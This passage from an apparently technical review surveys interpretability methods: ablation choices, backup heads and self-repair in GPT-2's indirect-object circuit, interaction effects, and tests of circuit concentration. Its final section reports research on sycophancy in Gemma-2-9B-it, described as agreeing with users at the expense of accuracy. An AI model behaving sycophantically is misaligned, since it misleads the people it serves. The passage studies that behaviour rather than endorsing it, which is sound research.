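where *w*ⱼ is the local spacing between the logarithms of the sizes. Going from 0.1% to 1% of the pool then counts about as much as going from 10% to 100%.

The choice of scale can reverse a ranking. The paper compares two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. In one, circuits recover the behaviour from the smallest sizes onward, while in the other, faithfulness stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the pool, then rises above the model's own performance.

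| Summary (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR, linear | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD, linear | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS, logarithmic | 0.76 | 0.59 |

CRS also caps the curve at 1, but the cap does not cause the reversal. The two linear figures together imply that the late curve lies above 1 by an area of about 0.03 and below it by about 0.02, so with a cap its linear area would be 0.98, still higher than 0.94. The logarithmic scale is better for measuring concentration because the interesting differences are between circuits of 5 and 50 members, and these differences barely affect a linear average over a large model.

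### What to put in a component's place

All of these numbers depend on what replaces the patched values. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt performance. It deletes the information that the component carried about the prompt, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the deletion shows how important the component was. They therefore propose replacing a component's value with the constant *a*\* that does the least damage:

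$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here *M*(*x*) is the model's normal output, *M*ᴬ(*x*, *a*) the output with component *A* fixed at *a*, and *L* the loss between the two, with *a*\* found by gradient descent. By construction no other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, so Li and Janson attribute any additional damage from such a replacement to spoofing. They compared methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small for the indirect-object task:

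| Replacement | Value put in | Optimal effect as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | average over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | value from a random prompt of the task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | value from a paired prompt with other names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | the constant *a*\* | 100% | 0.907 |

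For the median component, zeroing produces about nine times the effect of replacing it with the best constant. This inflation would not change the shares if it were the same for every component, but the low rank correlation for zeroing suggests that it varies widely.

Li and Janson also give an example in which the choice of replacement changes how concentrated an effect looks. They removed the subject from factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored windows of five attention layers in GPT-2 XL at the last token. When they removed the subject by adding random noise, the best window recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and windows around the middle layers (15 to 23) recovered 7.0% on average. When they replaced it with an optimal constant, the best window recovered 42.6% and the middle layers 1.7%. The ratio between the two rose from about 3 to 25.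 The peak is partly due to the method, because they trained a separate constant for each window to maximize its recovery, but this cannot explain why the middle layers' recovery fell.

A counterfactual value is usually best when a natural paired prompt exists, and optimal constants are useful for behaviours without one. The scores and the test should use the same kind of replacement, as in Dhawan's fly network. When Mueller and colleagues tested indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 by counterfactual patching, circuits from counterfactual EAP scores were on average 0.03 from perfect faithfulness, compared with 0.28 for circuits from mean scores and 0.29 for circuits from optimal scores.

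### Hook placement, floors and ceilings

Even a study that makes all of these choices well can patch the wrong thing. In each attention layer of GPT-2, the heads' outputs sit side by side in one vector, and an output matrix mixes them before the layer adds the result to the residual stream. To remove only one head, the code has to zero that head's slice before the mixing, because zeroing a slice of the same size afterwards removes part of every head's contribution.

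Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences on a task in which GPT-2 small repeats a sequence of four words. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the wrong and correct placements had a correlation of 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. The wrong version still produced a ranking, so nothing in the output would have alerted the analyst. A short test catches the mistake by checking that the intervention changes only the chosen head's slice of the input to the output matrix.

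Huang's tasks also show floor and ceiling effects. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples and 0.0% of a set of addition problems right. At 0%, no removal can lower accuracy, so every component appears irrelevant. Near 100%, accuracy changes only when a removal is large enough to change the answer. The log-probability of the correct answer could still change in both cases, and Huang used it to select and test heads.

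A joint curve measured in accuracy can make an evenly spread effect look concentrated, because accuracy has a ceiling. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.5 logits and five members each contribute 1. Removing up to three of them leaves the answer unchanged, and removing a fourth flips it. Accuracy doesn't change when any one member is removed alone, and the whole drop comes with the fourth removal, whichever member that is. The logit difference falls by 1 with each removal, so it shows five equal contributions. The same insensitivity may explain part of Senthil Kumar's median of 0%, since the original models answered nearly all examples correctly on three of the four tasks.

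### Matched controls and held-out prompts

A subset's effect should be compared with that of random subsets of the same size, because removing random edges can itself lower accuracy. In Senthil Kumar's experiments, removing a circuit lowered median accuracy on the indirect-object task from 0.99 to 0.52, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. On subject-verb agreement, random removal alone lowered median accuracy from 0.74 to 0.62.

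A circuit can easily beat random components drawn from anywhere in the model, because most of those do nothing for the task. Random components from the same layers as the circuit are a stricter control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) reports that 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of an effect, while random components matched by layer and kind (head or MLP) recovered about a third of it. Eftekharizadeh recommends also matching on generic importance, which is how much a component matters for producing any text, for the same reason that *Slaying the Hydra* subtracts damage to other tasks.

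The control also has to match the claim being tested. *Representations in Motion* (2026) patches the top 1 to 30 heads together and compares them with the same number of random heads from the model. A handful of top heads recovers most of the effect, while the random heads recover almost none. This shows only that the effect is sparse across the model's heads. To show that it is concentrated within the circuit, the random sets have to come from the circuit's other members.

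Finally, researchers should rank the members on one set of prompts and measure the top members' share of the total effect on another. Suppose 50 members have equal effects, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of half the true effect. On the prompts used for ranking, the top five will appear to hold about 19% of the total instead of their true 10%, because the ranking favours members whose effects were overestimated. On fresh prompts, their measured share will be about 10%.

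Huang chose the top five heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. The ranking of all 144 heads was stable (rank correlation 0.974), and the five had an average held-out effect of 0.412 nats of log-probability. Random heads averaged 0.029 and layer-matched heads 0.051, and none of 1,000 draws of either kind matched the chosen five's average. These are averages of single-head effects, so they don't measure the five heads' combined effect. To test whether the five matter specifically for copying, Huang then subtracted each head's effect on the addition problems. Their advantage over random heads was only suggestive (*p* = 0.078), and it was weaker still in a planned rerun with 500 examples (*p* = 0.274). Four of the five are in the model's first two layers, and Huang patched with zeros, so general disruption could account for part of their effect.

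## Backup and interacting components: the indirect-object circuit

The effect of removing several components together can differ widely from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Researchers have studied this most closely in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues sorted the circuit's 26 attention heads into seven classes by function, so an analyst can remove one head, one class or the whole circuit and compare the results.

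### The 26 heads and their work

In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero. The table describes what each class of heads does with the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to".

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about each word to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | attend from the second "John" to the first |
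| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to "Mary" from the last word and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | affect the answer more once the name movers are gone |

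Together, the heads find the name that occurs twice, rule it out and output the other one. A previous-token head leaves information about the first "John" on the word after it, which lets the induction heads find that place from the second "John". The duplicate-token heads find the first "John" directly. Both classes pass the position of the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads, which carry it to the last word of the prompt, where it steers the name movers away from "John". On average, the name movers give 59% of their attention to the correct name, and they copy whatever they attend to.

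Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of the circuit. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The heads show the same difference between single and joint removal.

### Removing single heads and whole classes

Changing the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads is enough to reverse the model's answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced these outputs with their values on sentences in which the two people had swapped roles, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. Reversing only the signal for the position of the first "John" brought it to −0.99, and reversing only the signal for the identity of the repeated name brought it to 1.77. A sum of the two signals, weighted 2.31 for position and 0.99 for identity, predicts the logit difference in all six combinations they tried with an average error of 7% of the baseline.

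The three name movers have the largest positive direct effects on the answer, but when Wang and colleagues removed them all at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Single-head effects are also misleading, in ways that depend on the direction of patching. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 1,000 prompt pairs, using three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts. Restoring name mover 9.9 in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Corrupting it in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the 12th-largest effect.

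The nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads show the opposite pattern. All nine rank among the top 26 heads under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising, with an effect of just 0.020. These heads support later ones, and a corrupted sentence with three different names contains no repetition for them to detect. The rankings also depend on the corrupted prompt. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead, all four induction heads ranked outside the top 26 under noising, including 5.5, which had ranked second with unrelated names.

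The gap between the two directions has an exact meaning. With *N* and *D* for the noising and denoising effects defined earlier,

$$N(S) = D(S) + I_{\text{rest}}(S)$$

where the last term is the interaction between *S* and the rest of the model. It measures how much the effect of *S* changes when everything else runs on the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one. For head 9.9 it is −2.281. A large negative value is what one would expect if the intact model has other ways to produce the right name.

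Interactions also make it hard to say what share of the model's effect the circuit accounts for. In the same experiments, patching the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. While the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads support the correct answer, and patching them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is patched, they push the answer towards the wrong name, and patching them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. The circuit's kill score would be about 1.3 here, and no single division of the total effect between the circuit and the other heads is correct in both situations.

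### Why removing the name movers does so little

After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues remeasured the other heads' direct effects and found that several now contributed much more to the correct name. They labelled eight of them backup name movers, choosing heads outside the other classes whose direct effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, head 11.2 favours the repeated name, and head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

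Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the backups take over. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their intact-model values, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups' output accounts for part of the compensation. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their members' individual effects.

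Researchers call this compensation self-repair. McGrath and colleagues, whose finding *Slaying the Hydra* cites, named it the Hydra effect after seeing later layers compensate for the removal of an earlier one. One possible cause is normalisation. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it, so removing one large contribution can increase the effect of all the others. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scale at its value in the intact model, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling explains only a small part of it.

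However, the eight backups may not be the main source of compensation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. These three are better described as additional name movers than as backups. Removing the name movers did raise the noising effects of other heads, from 0.05 to 0.31 for 10.2, from −0.36 to 0.24 for 11.2, by 0.10 for 10.6 and by 0.07 for 11.9.

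The largest reported change was in head 10.7, a negative name mover, which went from −1.25 to 0.27. That is an increase of 1.52, compared with about 1.03 for those four backups combined. This suggests much of the self-repair comes from a head that stops working against the right answer. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that the negative heads became less harmful after the knockout.

It is unclear why the model learned to do this. Wang and colleagues suggest dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so favors backup components, but they did not test this. The task doesn't seem to require so much redundancy, since Senthil Kumar's retraining produced a smaller circuit for it.

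### Redundant, joint and additive pairs

In Heimersheim and Nanda's two toy circuits, a component needs either one of its inputs A and B (OR) or both (AND). The table gives numbers for these circuits and adds a third case, in which each input contributes half of the behaviour. In all three cases, removing both inputs eliminates the whole behaviour, which is scored as 1.

| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Restore A | Restore B | Restore both |
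|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The interaction column is the joint noising effect minus the two single ones:

$$I(A,B) = N(\{A,B\}) - N(A) - N(B)$$

Larger sets also have interactions among three or more members. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect is the sum of all the single effects and all these interactions:

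$$N(S) = \sum_{i \in S} N(i) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \geq 2} I(T)$$

For the 26 heads, the second sum contains about 67 million terms, 325 of which are for pairs. The shares and participation ratios in the previous section use only the first sum.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the three cases AND, OR and additive gates, and work out which of them each kind of search finds. Noising and denoising both find all members of additive gates. Noising also finds all members of AND gates but misses some or all members of OR gates, and the reverse is true of denoising.

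A noising search can miss part or all of an OR gate, depending on how it selects components. Gradient scores miss both members, A and B, because removing either one alone changes nothing. A greedy search that tests A first discards it, because removing it causes no loss. Removing B then causes a loss of 1, so the search keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Methods that learn which edges to keep also find only part of the gate.

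Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit needs only one member of each OR gate, but every member of the AND and additive gates. A search for this circuit will therefore tend to discard backups, and the circuit it returns will look more concentrated than the mechanism in the model.

They also propose a way to tell the gates apart. The method derives one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then classifies an edge as AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and additive if it appears in both. They tested this on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges of the same type into the same component. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For additive edges, removing two did much more damage, and for OR edges, removing only one did little. The two circuits must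 be similar in size, or additive edges that appear only in the larger one will be misclassified as AND or OR.

The sign of an interaction does not by itself identify a gate. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of the nine earlier heads have negative interactions, as expected of components that work in a chain. But the S-inhibition heads have positive interactions with the negative name movers, which the table would classify as redundancy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing S-inhibition head 8.6 halved the harm done by negative name mover 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62, so the two heads are not substitutes for each other.

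### Pairwise and conditional ablation

The most direct remedy is to remove components in pairs as well as singly and calculate each pair's interaction. This is feasible in GPT-2 small, which has 10,296 pairs of heads, but requires much more compute in larger models. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* contains such measurements for gender bias in GPT-2 small. For pairs of heads in layers 6, 8 and 9, the joint effect differed from the sum of the single effects by less than 0.005. For pairs of MLP layers on another dataset, the differences ranged from about −37 to +11. These figures are changes in a ratio of probabilities, which is a nonlinear measure, so they may partly reflect the choice of output measure.

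Pairwise ablation misses redundancy when more than two components can substitute for one another. If any one of three components is enough, removing one or two doesn't change the result, so every individual effect and every pairwise interaction is 0. Only removing all three shows that the model depends on them.

Conditional co-ablation avoids this by starting from a set of components that the analyst already considers important. Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's effect in the intact model, remove the whole primary set, measure the candidate's effect again, and rank candidates by the growth between the two. For a primary set *P* and a candidate *u*, the score is

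$$G(u) = V\big(z_P - z_{P \cup \{u\}}\big) - V\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

where *z* with a subscript stands for the logits after removing that set. *V* is the variance of the change in logits across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. It measures any change in the output, so the method doesn't need to know the right answer. An irrelevant component scores 0 because its effect is zero both times, while a dormant backup has no effect at first and a large one later. Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed for each component from the intact model alone can always tell these two apart.

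The change in a candidate's effect on the logits includes its interactions with every subset of *P*. When *P* is the three name movers, the method takes 284 evaluations to test the other 141 heads. Pairing each of those heads with each name mover would take 423 evaluations and miss interactions among three or four heads.

On this circuit, a randomly chosen documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The figure was 66.5% for the best ranking from the intact model and 75.8% for a ranking based only on effects measured after the removal. To check whether the 94.1% depended on removing the name movers in particular, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. When they removed those sets instead, the 94.1% fell to about 40%.

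The eight top-ranked heads also had a causal effect. Holding them at their values from the intact model after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups. Adding the eight heads to a circuit without backups halved its shortfall on a completeness test.

The ranking assumes that the analyst has already found the right primary set, and a wrong set gives a different list. The evidence beyond this circuit is also weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. It is also unclear how the method could recover the eight documented backups so well when Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them barely respond. This could be because the two studies removed heads differently, or because Gong and colleagues measured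 changes in the whole output distribution while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only the logit difference between two names.

### Pinning downstream components

*Slaying the Hydra* describes a method that prevents backups from responding. The analyst patches a set *M* to its corrupted values, holds some later components *W* at their clean values, and lets everything else recompute:

$$N(M; W) = m(x) - m(x \mid M \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow x)$$

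The pinned components are called witnesses, a term from the study of actual causation. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's rock is right behind and would have broken it without her throw. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as the cause.

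In a circuit, the analyst rarely knows in advance which components are waiting to take over, so the method averages over random choices of *W*. This reverses the order of the two groups in the indirect-object circuit:

| Noising effect | Name movers | Backup name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Scored alone | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| With downstream components pinned | 1.16 | 0.60 |

When scored alone, the backups appear about five times as important as the heads they back up. With pinning, the name movers' effect is about twice that of the backups. The backups still score 0.60, which fits the finding that some of them contribute even when the name movers are working.

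Pinning only helps with backups that are idle on the clean prompt. In the OR case above, if A and B are both active, pinning B keeps it active, so removing A still doesn't change the output. The analyst has to patch both together to see their effect. Pinning can also hide effects. The S-inhibition heads act by changing what the name movers attend to, so patching an S-inhibition head while pinning the name movers blocks the path being measured.

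### Learning which sets to patch

The remaining option is to search over whole sets without assuming which members interact. There are too many sets to test them all, since ten heads can be chosen out of 144 in more than 700 trillion ways. Multi-component causal tracing instead gives each component a continuous weight between 0 and 1 that mixes its original value with its value on the other prompt, and adjusts all the weights by gradient ascent to increase the joint effect. A penalty gradually pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 until the set has the desired size. On GPT-2 medium, this took less time than ranking single components and was 229 times faster than greedy search.

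JuntaLearner, the search method from *Slaying the Hydra*, patches complete sets instead of mixing values in the forward pass:

1. Give every head a trainable score, starting at zero.
2. Add random noise to the scores and take the *k* highest heads as a set. Draw several sets this way.
3. Patch each set and measure its joint noising effect on the same prompt pairs.
4. Adjust the scores to make sets with large effects more likely.
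5. Repeat with smaller and smaller *k*, for example 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 in GPT-2 small.
6. Rank the heads by the gradients their scores received during training, with a cap so that one lucky draw cannot decide a head's rank.

Large sets at the start can include both a component and its backup, and the smaller sets later help separate the important members from the rest. This schedule gave better kill, faithfulness and net scores than training on single heads throughout, on all three models tested (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B).

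JuntaLearner's advantage over exact single-head patching is much smaller. Over 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner with one fixed configuration per model averaged 0.65 for kill, 0.59 for faithfulness and 0.48 for net. Ranking heads by the signed effect of noising each one alone gave 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47. Choosing the best configuration separately for each task and measure raised JuntaLearner's averages to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but these averages are biased in its favour because the configurations were chosen using the same scores that are reported. JuntaLearner has a clearer advantage in speed on large models. Training on Llama took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

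The indirect-object circuit suggests why single noising does so well despite missing the name movers' importance. Single noising ranks the heads that detect the repeated name highly, and the name movers and their backups both depend on what those heads detect. Removing these earlier heads can therefore disable the behaviour even if some backups haven't been found.

JuntaLearner can also pin downstream heads during training, but this did not generally help. Compared with no pinning, pinning every eligible head lowered kill, faithfulness and net (the measure of task specificity) on both GPT-2 and Llama, though each estimated change was smaller than its standard deviation. On Qwen3, it raised net by 0.7 standard deviations but lowered kill by 1.8 and faithfulness by 2.5. However, the highest net score on each of the five Qwen3 tasks came from a configuration with pinning.

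These results are consistent with the corrected ranking of the name movers. The kill test removes a circuit and lets the remaining components respond, so a circuit scores well only if it includes the backups or if removing it cuts off their inputs. Pinning instead credits the components that produce the behaviour in the intact model, and removing only those may not disable the behaviour.

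## What tests on real circuits have found

Outside the indirect-object circuit, researchers have found behaviours that depend on a single edge and others in which no component has much effect alone. Some of these studies look for the edges a behaviour needs and others for the edges that are enough to produce it, and these two sets can differ greatly in size.

### A small necessary core in a large circuit

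Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the circuit that language models use to predict whether a passive sentence should continue with a person or a thing. Their clean prompts should continue with a person ("The victim was examined by the") and their corrupted prompts with an inanimate cause ("The victim was blinded by the"). Because no single word is the right answer, they measured the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus that of a similar number of nouns for things. They kept only the 45–50% of prompt pairs in which this difference favored the correct category on both prompts.

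In each of four models, they ranked the edges with EAP-IG and took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Then, in the full model, they patched only the 20 top-ranked edges with values from the corrupted prompt. For comparison, they did the same with nine consecutive bands of 20 edges, covering ranks 21 to 200, and with 100 random sets of 20 edges from the same range. The table shows the faithfulness that remained, where 1 is the model's normal output on the clean prompt and 0 is its output on the corrupted one.

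| Model | Edges in the circuit | Top 20 patched | Most damaging other band | Most damaging random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

The effect is very concentrated when measured by necessity. Patching twenty edges, which make up 1.5% of the circuit in GPT-2 small and 0.1% in Llama, removes nearly all of the behaviour. The comparison sets also come from inside the circuit, as a claim of concentration requires. After patching, the models responded almost as if they had been given the corrupted prompt. If patching had only done general damage, so that information about the verb was lost, their responses would have fallen somewhere between those for the two prompts.

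The effect is spread out when measured by sufficiency. Punzo and colleagues tested circuits of 30 to 300 edges, and none reached a faithfulness of 0.85 in any model. The effective subset therefore has more than 300 edges under the faithfulness test, compared with at most 20 under noising.

One plausible reason is that the top 20 edges include a bottleneck near the input. The two prompts differ only in the verb, and the edge from the embedding to the first MLP has one of the highest scores. That MLP adds little to the answer directly, while later MLPs add much more. Corrupting the verb's information where it enters would change every later path, even if those paths use many edges.

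Punzo and colleagues also looked for a backup circuit by deleting edges and running EAP-IG again on the rest of the graph. After they deleted the top 20 edges, the best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.016 to 0.056, depending on the model. After they deleted the whole original circuit, no new circuit exceeded 0.0005. They caution that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more edges. The patching experiment makes that unlikely for these prompts, because it left all the other edges free to respond and faithfulness still fell to almost zero.

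The circuit's size also depended on which answers the researchers counted. When they used names of people, places and organisations as answers instead of common nouns, and dropped the final "the" from the prompts, the smallest sufficient circuit in Llama shrank from 16,806 edges to 1,358, of which 1,272 were already in the larger circuit. The original circuits did not transfer to every version of the task. On sentences from another dataset, again with names as answers, they were right 5–52% of the time, compared with 84–94% for the full models.

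### Components that matter for every task

The comparison sets show that the top 20 edges matter more for animacy than other edges do, but not that they matter more for animacy than for other tasks. This distinction is especially important here because the first MLP ranks so highly, and in GPT-2 small, patching the first MLP removes every behaviour that *Slaying the Hydra* compared.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested circuits for this kind of specificity in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of heads and MLPs with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half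 of the prompts. They then zeroed all the circuit's components at once and measured accuracy on new prompts. As a control, they zeroed the same number of heads and MLPs chosen at random from outside the circuit.

With EAP-IG scores, a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a single prompt belonged to the circuit for that prompt's task. Zeroing the circuit did clearly more damage than zeroing the control set on every task except Boolean logic.

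The circuits looked much less convincing when Li and Subramani compared tasks. On average, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. With relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a relevance score passed back through the layers, the gap was 5.4 points. The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 on the measure that Méloux and colleagues used. Most of the shared components were MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the few shared attention heads had general-purpose roles.

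Each of these circuits may still have important task-specific components despite the small gap, because the circuits overlap only partly. If zeroing the shared MLPs already brings accuracy close to its floor, also zeroing a few task-specific heads cannot lower it much further, even if the intact model relies on those heads. Detecting their importance requires removing the shared and task-specific components separately.

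Li and Subramani found much stronger task specificity when they treated each MLP neuron as a component. Zeroing a task's own neurons did far more damage than zeroing another task's neurons, and it removed about 51 points more of the model's original accuracy than zeroing random ones. The indirect-object task and Boolean logic were exceptions, where zeroing the task's neurons had little effect beyond the control. Yet the neurons in a task's circuit made up only 3.9% of a typical prompt's selection. Because each of these neurons appears in at least half of the selections, a typical task circuit can have at most 7.8% as many neurons as one selection, which is under 1% of the model's MLP neurons, or very roughly one to three thousand.

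This is the study's best evidence for a small, task-specific set of components with a large effect. But a few thousand neurons are far too many to inspect one by one, and the other 96% of each prompt's selection varies from prompt to prompt. The circuit found also depends on the attribution method. For the same task, the EAP-IG and relevance-patching circuits of heads and MLPs overlapped by only 0.23, less than the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

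### One dominant edge or several

Two nearly identical tasks produced one of the clearest contrasts between a concentrated and a distributed effect. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. A state consists of one of four regions and a hidden bit. The region depends only on which moves have occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order. The two tasks, Q8 and D8, are named after the mathematical groups that define their rules. They use the same regions and moves, and differ only in when a move flips the hidden bit.

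Shih and colleagues edited the residual stream at the token where the model had written the hidden bit, flipping the encoded bit but leaving the visible text unchanged. The model then usually applied the next move to the edited state. The share of predictions that followed the edited state exceeded the share that followed the original by 0.595 in Q8 and 0.825 in D8.

To find which components carried the edit's effect, the researchers masked 38 candidates one at a time. The candidates were attention edges into the position where the model predicts the next hidden bit, and groups of the weights added in training, all between layers 12 and 27. The researchers chose the candidates in advance rather than by attribution, so other components remain untested.

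In Q8, masking one attention edge in layer 22, from the written hidden bit to the position of the prediction, lowered the effect from 0.595 to 0.035, a reduction of 94%. Restoring the edge's contribution brought the effect back to 0.595, and masking a matching edge from the region token left it at 0.59. The next most important candidate removed only 15% of the effect. On a second sample of prompts, masking the original edge lowered the effect from 0.525 to −0.050.

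In D8, the same edge was the most important candidate, but masking it removed only 24% of the effect. Shih and colleagues then masked it together with three others: two more from the hidden bit in layers 23 and 25, and one from the move token in layer 19. This removed an average of 68.7% of the effect over ten samples of prompts. They had used two of the samples to choose the edges, but the average over the other eight was still 68.4%. They describe the route as only partly localised because they had set 70% in advance as the threshold for a strong result.

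"Distributed" is relative here, since four of 38 candidates carrying two-thirds of an effect would count as concentrated in many other studies. The four-edge set didn't reach the 80% level, so the size of the effective subset at that level is unknown. The difference from Q8 is still large, and model size, prompt format and the method of selecting candidates cannot explain it, because these were the same for both tasks.

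The edited information was compact in both Q8 and D8. Changing one direction in the 3,584-dimensional residual stream was enough to produce the full effect in Q8, and changing two was enough in D8. A compact representation therefore does not imply that only one or two edges read it.

The 94% is also a share of the edit's effect, not of the model's ability to do the task. Masking the layer-22 edge left the model's ordinary predictions intact, at 82% and 79% correct on the two samples, where guessing would give 50%. The model must therefore have another way to obtain the hidden bit without the edit. Shih and colleagues replicated the edit in Mistral-7B but did not scan for routes there, so it is unknown whether another model would divide the effect in the same way.

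### Heads that compensate as a group

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, is much harder to reduce to a pair of prompts. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied it in Gemma-2-9B-it with 948 descriptions of social pressure, such as a manager asking for approval of a misleading report. The system prompt gave the model either a neutral persona or one of three sycophantic ones, motivated by warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict.

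As with D8, a compact representation did not lead to an equally compact set of heads. Adding eight directions to the residual stream of a neutral run reproduced, on average, 98% of the change produced by the approval-seeking persona. But when Jain and colleagues zeroed the outputs of 96 attention heads one at a time, they found none that was selectively important for that persona, compared with 26 for the warm persona.

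They then zeroed groups of heads together. The damage in the table is the divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after removal.

| Persona | Six heads: sum of single effects | Six heads: joint effect | Ten heads: sum of single effects | Ten heads: joint effect | Ten heads: share of full-layer effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.072 | 0.070 | 4.4% |
| Approval-seeking | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 1.6% |
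| Conflict-avoidant | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 0.061 | 1.7% |

Removing the six heads together did only 17–24% as much damage as the sum of their single effects. For the first two personas, that was about as much damage as removing an average one of them alone. Jain and colleagues conclude that the heads compensate for one another. But removing ten heads together did roughly as much damage as the sum of their single effects for the warm persona, and more than the sum for the other two. The damage was 12 to 22 times that from removing the six together.

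With the warm persona, removing heads 22.3 and 22.9 together did 1.7 times as much damage as the sum of their single effects, while removing 22.10 and 22.11 together did about a quarter as much as the sum of theirs. A curve that adds up single-head effects would therefore have underestimated the damage from the first pair and overestimated the damage from the second.

The ten heads' joint effect is small compared with that of zeroing a full layer, and Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that the computation is distributed. That conclusion is weaker than the percentages suggest, for several reasons:

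- Zeroing a full layer damages everything the layer does, including producing grammatical text. A group of heads could carry most of the sycophancy and still have only a few percent of that effect.
- The average single effect is higher among the ten heads than among the six for all three personas. The ranking therefore did not follow the size of single effects, and another set of ten might do more damage.
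- The 96 heads come from only six of the model's layers.

The experiment gives good evidence that heads interact, but it doesn't establish how many heads carry the sycophantic part of the effect.

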